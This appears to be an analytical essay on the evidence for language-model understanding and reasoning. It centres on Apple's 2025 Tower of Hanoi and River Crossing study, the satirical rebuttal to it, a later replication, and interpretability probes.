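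A few passed tests can outweigh even a very low prior. Suppose the probability of understanding starts at 1 in 1,000, and each pass favours understanding by 9 to 1. One pass raises the probability to only about .009, which is easy to mistake for no change, but three raise it to .42 and four to .87 if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. A sceptic may reasonably reply that they aren't, because contamination or a shared shortcut could produce many passes at once, and researchers can check whether this happened.

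### The enthusiasts' errors

Defenders of language models often reply that humans are parrots too, since people also recombine patterns they have picked up from others. If so, recombining patterns does not rule out understanding. But the reply gives no reason to think that models understand, because a system without understanding could also recombine patterns.

Good prediction is another doubtful sign of understanding. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses work by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who tested small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks for which the ideal predictions can be calculated exactly. The networks came close to the ideal, which shows that they can approximate Bayesian prediction, but not that they understand what the tasks are about. Training directly rewards accurate prediction, so a network might well predict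 accurately whether or not it understands the task.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four judged that the best models had reached the first two. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a central step in their argument, that we infer other people's understanding from what they do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

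The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment on that article that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He also defended treating people and computers differently, arguing that a quick look is normally enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if many people have been making convincing fakes.

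The fruit comparison is a sound point about likelihoods. Trusting a person's exam score more than a model's is not bias if the model may have seen the questions. The look-up table is less persuasive. Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so the example shows that unintelligent success is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system need not be so big, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

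Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, gives a different answer. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what they do. On this view, only behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain would establish general intelligence. No behaviour could meet this standard, because everything a model does comes from its mechanism. A model would produce text one token at a time whether or not it understood the text, so the fact that it does so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

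In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) write that behavioural similarity alone "provides no insight" into whether a model's underlying processes support general intelligence. But they also use behaviour as evidence against the models. In one comparison, models often rated news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts where people held back because there was little evidence. If this overconfidence is evidence against a model's judgment, appropriate caution would have to be evidence for it.

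### Evidence from inside the models

To test how strongly a language model's success indicates a cognitive ability, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes building systems that lack cognitive abilities but match the model's outputs or benchmark score. If a crude program does equally well, success is weak evidence of the ability, though this would not show that the language model works like the crude program.

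Researchers can also study a model's internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this matters more for models than for people. Psychologists know a lot about how people solve problems and what interferes, such as inattention, so they can often infer a person's method from behaviour. Much less is known about the methods that models learn or the other factors that affect their behaviour, and the same behaviour fits many hypotheses. Mechanistic interpretability may be able to distinguish between them.

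In a well-known example, researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain that such studies use probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity alone. The probes could recover the state of the Othello board. When the researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match.

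A network that only strung together familiar sequences would probably not have an internal board that controlled its moves, so the result is strong evidence that this network was not parroting, even though it learned from form alone. The result also counts against the 2021 paper's general claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. But an Othello board is a very small world, and Bender and Koller could still object that nothing connects the network's internal squares to a real board.

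Friedman and Duede also describe circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied to language models in 2025. The method replaces parts of a model with simpler components, which are trained to reproduce the outputs of those parts with far fewer components active at once. Researchers can then trace how one internal feature affects another and, eventually, the choice of the next word. In one task, a model had to write a rhyming couplet, and the researchers traced features that influenced its word choices. Friedman and Duede report another researcher's view that such features have some marks of an intention, such as abstract content, but not all. The strength of this evidence depends on how faithfully the simpler components copy the original model.

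Friedman and Duede doubt that internal evidence can settle questions about mental states without behavioural evidence. Some researchers have trained probes to find a pattern of activity inside a model that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, though later probes did better. Even a reliable probe might track something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe, rather than truth itself.

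A probe also might not distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Both states can guide what a system does across many subjects, so a probe could give the same result for either. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend changing the evidence and the stakes separately and observing what the model does.

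Their argument is compatible with a modest reading of the ICML abstract, which is about the computations behind a task and not about beliefs. Altering a network's internal activity is a more informative test of whether it keeps track of an Othello board than watching it make another thousand legal moves. To find out whether a model believes a statement, researchers also need to see how it behaves when circumstances change. But changing the stakes usually means changing the prompt, and the new wording alone may change the answer. A fair test would therefore include prompts that differ just as much in wording but keep the stakes the same.

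## Failure read as proof of no reasoning: Apple's puzzle study of 2025

In June 2025, a team at Apple reported a much-discussed set of failures that sceptics could use in their arguments. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long stretch of "thinking" before they answer. The team distrusted ordinary mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 but models scored lower, as one would expect if the older questions were in the models' training data.

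The team used four puzzles instead. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks in a given order. Adding pieces makes each puzzle harder without changing its rules.

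The study mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without the long thinking. Each model usually made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer a failure.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly changed the puzzle size at which they failed.

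Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Others went further. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes Ruben Hassid, the creator of an AI writing tool, as saying Apple had just proved that these models "don't actually reason at all". The blogger thezvi wrote in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* that Hassid's post had 12 million views, and objected more to how people presented the experiments than to the experiments themselves. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs".

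Whether the failures justify any of this depends on how often a system that can reason would fail the same puzzles. That rate is very different for the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

### Long answers and small slips

The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. If a solver knows the method but gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless answer is *p* raised to the number of moves.

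| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A single failure at eight disks is about four times as likely from a solver that cannot do the puzzle at all as from one with 99.9% accuracy per move. At ten disks, it is only about 1.6 times as likely. At 15 disks, even a solver with 99.99% accuracy per move fails 96% of the time, so failure there is almost no evidence of inability.

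Repeated failures are stronger evidence. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would have about a 1 in 68,000 chance of failing all 25 attempts at ten disks, so a model that scored zero there was less accurate than that, though perhaps not by much. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and have a 43% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row. R1's performance collapsed at nine disks, but a constant error rate per move could easily produce that result without any threshold at which reasoning stops.

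Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation by making R1 always pick its most probable next token, which removes the randomness from its answers. R1 still failed, starting at one disk fewer than before. Random choice of tokens was therefore not the main cause, but a model can also make an error because its most probable token is wrong.

A constant error rate per move does not fully explain the failures, because the first mistake would then come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the tower. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. It seems to have been less reliable on the bigger puzzle from early on, which is better evidence of a weakness in planning than the scores of zero are.

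Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that we invented computers to do long, tedious problems reliably, and that AGI should combine that reliability with human adaptability. This is a reasonable thing to want from AGI, but it changes the question from whether the models can reason to whether they are reliable enough. The Hanoi results are much better evidence about reliability than about reasoning.

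### Impossible crossings and short ones

In Apple's River Crossing puzzles with more than three pairs, the boat held three people. Puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with a boat that size. On those puzzles, a perfect reasoner and a model choosing moves at random would both score zero, so the likelihood ratio of a zero is 1.

The models' replies could still have been informative, since a good reasoner might point out that the puzzle has no solution. However, the team analysed only replies that followed the requested format, which included a list of moves, so it may have excluded such a reply before scoring.

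In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and pointed out that most of the models' trouble began at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because small slips cannot account for it. A solver who knew the method and made each move with 99% accuracy would finish 11 crossings about 90% of the time. Claude's first illegal move came as early as the fourth crossing. In one attempt with only two pairs, it wrongly flagged a violation of the rule about agents.

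The team suggested that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models' training data contained few of them. That is doubtful for three pairs, because that version is centuries old and its solution is widely available as the jealous husbands problem. A model that relied on recall should have done well on it, unless recasting the characters as actors and agents obscured the resemblance.

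### A joke that passed as a refutation

Within days, a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) was circulating. Its first author was Anthropic's model Claude Opus, listed as "C. Opus", and its second was Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They argued that Apple's results came mainly from the design of the experiments, and they were right that some of the river crossings were impossible.

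"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a comment on Apple's study, was wrong about the Tower of Hanoi. Its first version claimed that the puzzles exceeded the models' output limits at the sizes where the models failed. A later version claimed only a risk of exceeding the limits, and conceded that the collapse came well before the limits were reached. The original claim assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step. Apple's prompt asked for complete lists when a model considered possible solutions, but not at every step. At the comment's estimate of five tokens per move, one ten-disk list takes about 5,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000.

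The comment's arithmetic is also wrong. Its formula for the tokens needed, about 5(2^N − 1)², allows at most six disks within 64,000 tokens, not the seven or eight that Opus and Lawsen gave. R1 sometimes solved eight. Opus and Lawsen also calculated how small errors multiply over a long answer, which was a better objection, but they set it aside, arguing that models can notice their limitations and adapt.

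Output limits explain failure at 15 disks, where listing the moves once would take more than 160,000 tokens, and the revised Apple paper omits puzzles with more than 12. But output limits do not explain failure at eight, which is why Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called the token objection a "partial truth". Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 100 of the roughly 1,000 needed for ten disks. A model that had only run out of room would produce a list that was correct up to the point where it stopped.

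Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. A model could pass this test either by understanding the puzzle or by having memorised the program, which is a standard exercise for programming students. The models' defenders interpreted this success as one-sidedly as the sceptics had interpreted the failures.

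Lawsen then explained that the paper was a joke. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying it was intended as "obvious satire", and the news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen was alarmed by how many people took it seriously. VentureBeat had presented it as a new paper responding to Apple's. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still sharing it as a refutation after Lawsen had admitted it was a joke.

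The comment probably succeeded partly because its claim about River Crossing was true, important and easy to check. Readers who checked it had some reason to trust the rest, though a mistake in one of Apple's experiments is little evidence about token limits in another. The comment also fitted what people who doubted Apple already believed. A reader who stopped there would not have considered that, with a language model available to write it, such a fluent, technical-looking rebuttal was quite likely to appear whether or not Apple's main results were sound. The fact that the comment was a joke doesn't support Apple's conclusions either, since Lawsen's intentions don't affect whether six pairs can cross the river.

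### The replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on Hanoi puzzles of each size from three to ten disks. They asked for only a few moves at a time, then put the resulting position into a new prompt and asked for the next few, so no single reply had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. That part of Apple's result held, and output length does not explain it well. Accumulating slips remain a possible explanation, because all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle still had to be right.

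In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns. They began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves. Most of the time they made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. A single copy did better, so the arrangement must have caused much of the trouble. Anyone who had seen only the second version might have concluded that Gemini could barely plan.

For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini did far better than Apple's models had. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 crossings. The method is simple, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, but the result shows that Gemini could repeat a simple procedure many times without a mistake. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings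 work.

Gemini also solved the two-seat puzzles easily, including Apple's three-pair puzzle. Apple's best evidence therefore seems to show a weakness of particular models rather than of all reasoning models.

Apple's finding about shrinking effort partly held. Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the Hanoi puzzles it could not solve, but the two copies working together kept using many. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take heavy token use as a possible sign that a model "believes" it can find a solution. Token count is weak evidence for this, since a pair of models stuck in a loop will also use many tokens.

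### What a failure is a failure of

The Decoder also reports a broader objection from Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models. Chan argues that the debate wrongly treats real reasoning and rote memorisation as the only options. People catch a ball using learned rules of thumb rather than by solving equations, and Chan thinks models likewise move from single examples to rough rules and then to broader ones. If so, failure on a large puzzle may show where a rule stops working without showing that the model only memorises. Chan would rather know whether a model's strategies work on complex real-world tasks.

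Chan sees the shrinking effort as a sign of good judgment, because a model facing thousands of tedious moves is right to look for an alternative. Some replies fit this description. Opus and Lawsen quote one in which a model gave the pattern for the Tower of Hanoi and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Apple tested three reasoning models on four puzzles and saw effort shrink in most of the pairings. Only the Tower of Hanoi has answers anywhere near that long, so tedium can be only part of the explanation.

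Chan also asks why anyone should judge a model without its tools, when a model with a code interpreter can solve the 15-disk puzzle at once. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam meant to test whether they understand integration. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a teacher testing understanding would not set a thousand integrals and fail everyone who got one wrong.

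Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give a more general account of such disputes in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability, when an auxiliary factor may have caused the failure. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: task demands unrelated to the ability, limits on how much the model can compute before it answers, and interference from another process inside the model.

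One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside one another. People had outperformed models at matching subjects with verbs in these sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

It is harder to say whether carrying out a thousand moves is an auxiliary demand. For Millière and Rathkopf, that depends on whether the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. A cap on output length would clearly meet that condition, but a slip at move 101 may not, because the same parts that produced the first hundred correct moves may also have produced the wrong one. Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as part of reasoning, so for them a slip is a failure of reasoning by definition. Running the puzzle more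 times would give a better measure of the slips but would not settle that disagreement.

Defenders may also blame every failure on an auxiliary factor, much as some sceptics discount every success. Researchers can test this by removing the suspected factor and running the task again. Adding examples raised the models' scores on nested sentences, but Gemini still failed at eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time.

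Millière and Rathkopf call a second bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means treating a model's method as inferior because people do not use it. If a model added numbers by an unusual method that worked for any numbers, they would count that as real competence. A similar bias may have affected interpretations of Apple's results. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", and cited their failure to do better when given the algorithm.

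That failure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Hanoi algorithm is so well known that the models had probably learned it already, in which case printing it in the prompt would not help even a skilled model. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the less familiar Checker Jumping gave the same result. But the procedure they supplied for it was to try every possible move and back out of dead ends, which leaves the solver to do most of the work of finding the solution.

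The models' written thinking is also a doubtful guide to how they reach their answers. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles Claude often reached the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment from Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing a model's correct thinking text with wrong or irrelevant text did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. If the text can matter so little, its messiness or tidiness is poor evidence of whether the model reasoned well.

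### The Olympiad medals and later models

In July 2025, the month after Apple's study came out, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Quanta Magazine quotes Marcus and Ernest Davis as saying that even very successful mathematicians might keep such a medal on their CVs all their lives. The problems are new every year, and contestants must write full proofs. A model that could only repeat memorised patterns would have been very unlikely to do so well, so these results are strong evidence against Hassid's version of Apple's result. So are OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes proof and its solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open problem that, according to Quanta Magazine, fell to one of its reasoning models in May 2026.

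The Olympiad gold medals are almost no evidence against the narrower claim that models become unreliable over long mechanical procedures. An Olympiad proof has far fewer steps than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, and the solver can go back and check each step. A person could win a gold medal and still make a mistake somewhere in those 1,023 moves. The winning models were also not the ones Apple had tested.

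Sébastien Bubeck, who led the *Sparks* paper on GPT-4 and now works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no puzzle scores, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati thinks Apple found a real limit, an "inference horizon" beyond which a model's training no longer lets it follow a procedure. He thinks newer models have extended this horizon unevenly.

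A newer model's success with 12 disks would be consistent with all of these views. Bubeck would expect it, Kambhampati could say that the horizon had moved, and a lower rate of slips could also explain it. A more informative test would be to start the disks in unusual legal positions, scattered over the three pegs, in puzzles that take as many moves as the standard ones. A model that had learned a general method should do about equally well on both kinds of puzzle, while one that had absorbed many examples of the standard solution should make its first mistake much sooner on the unusual ones.
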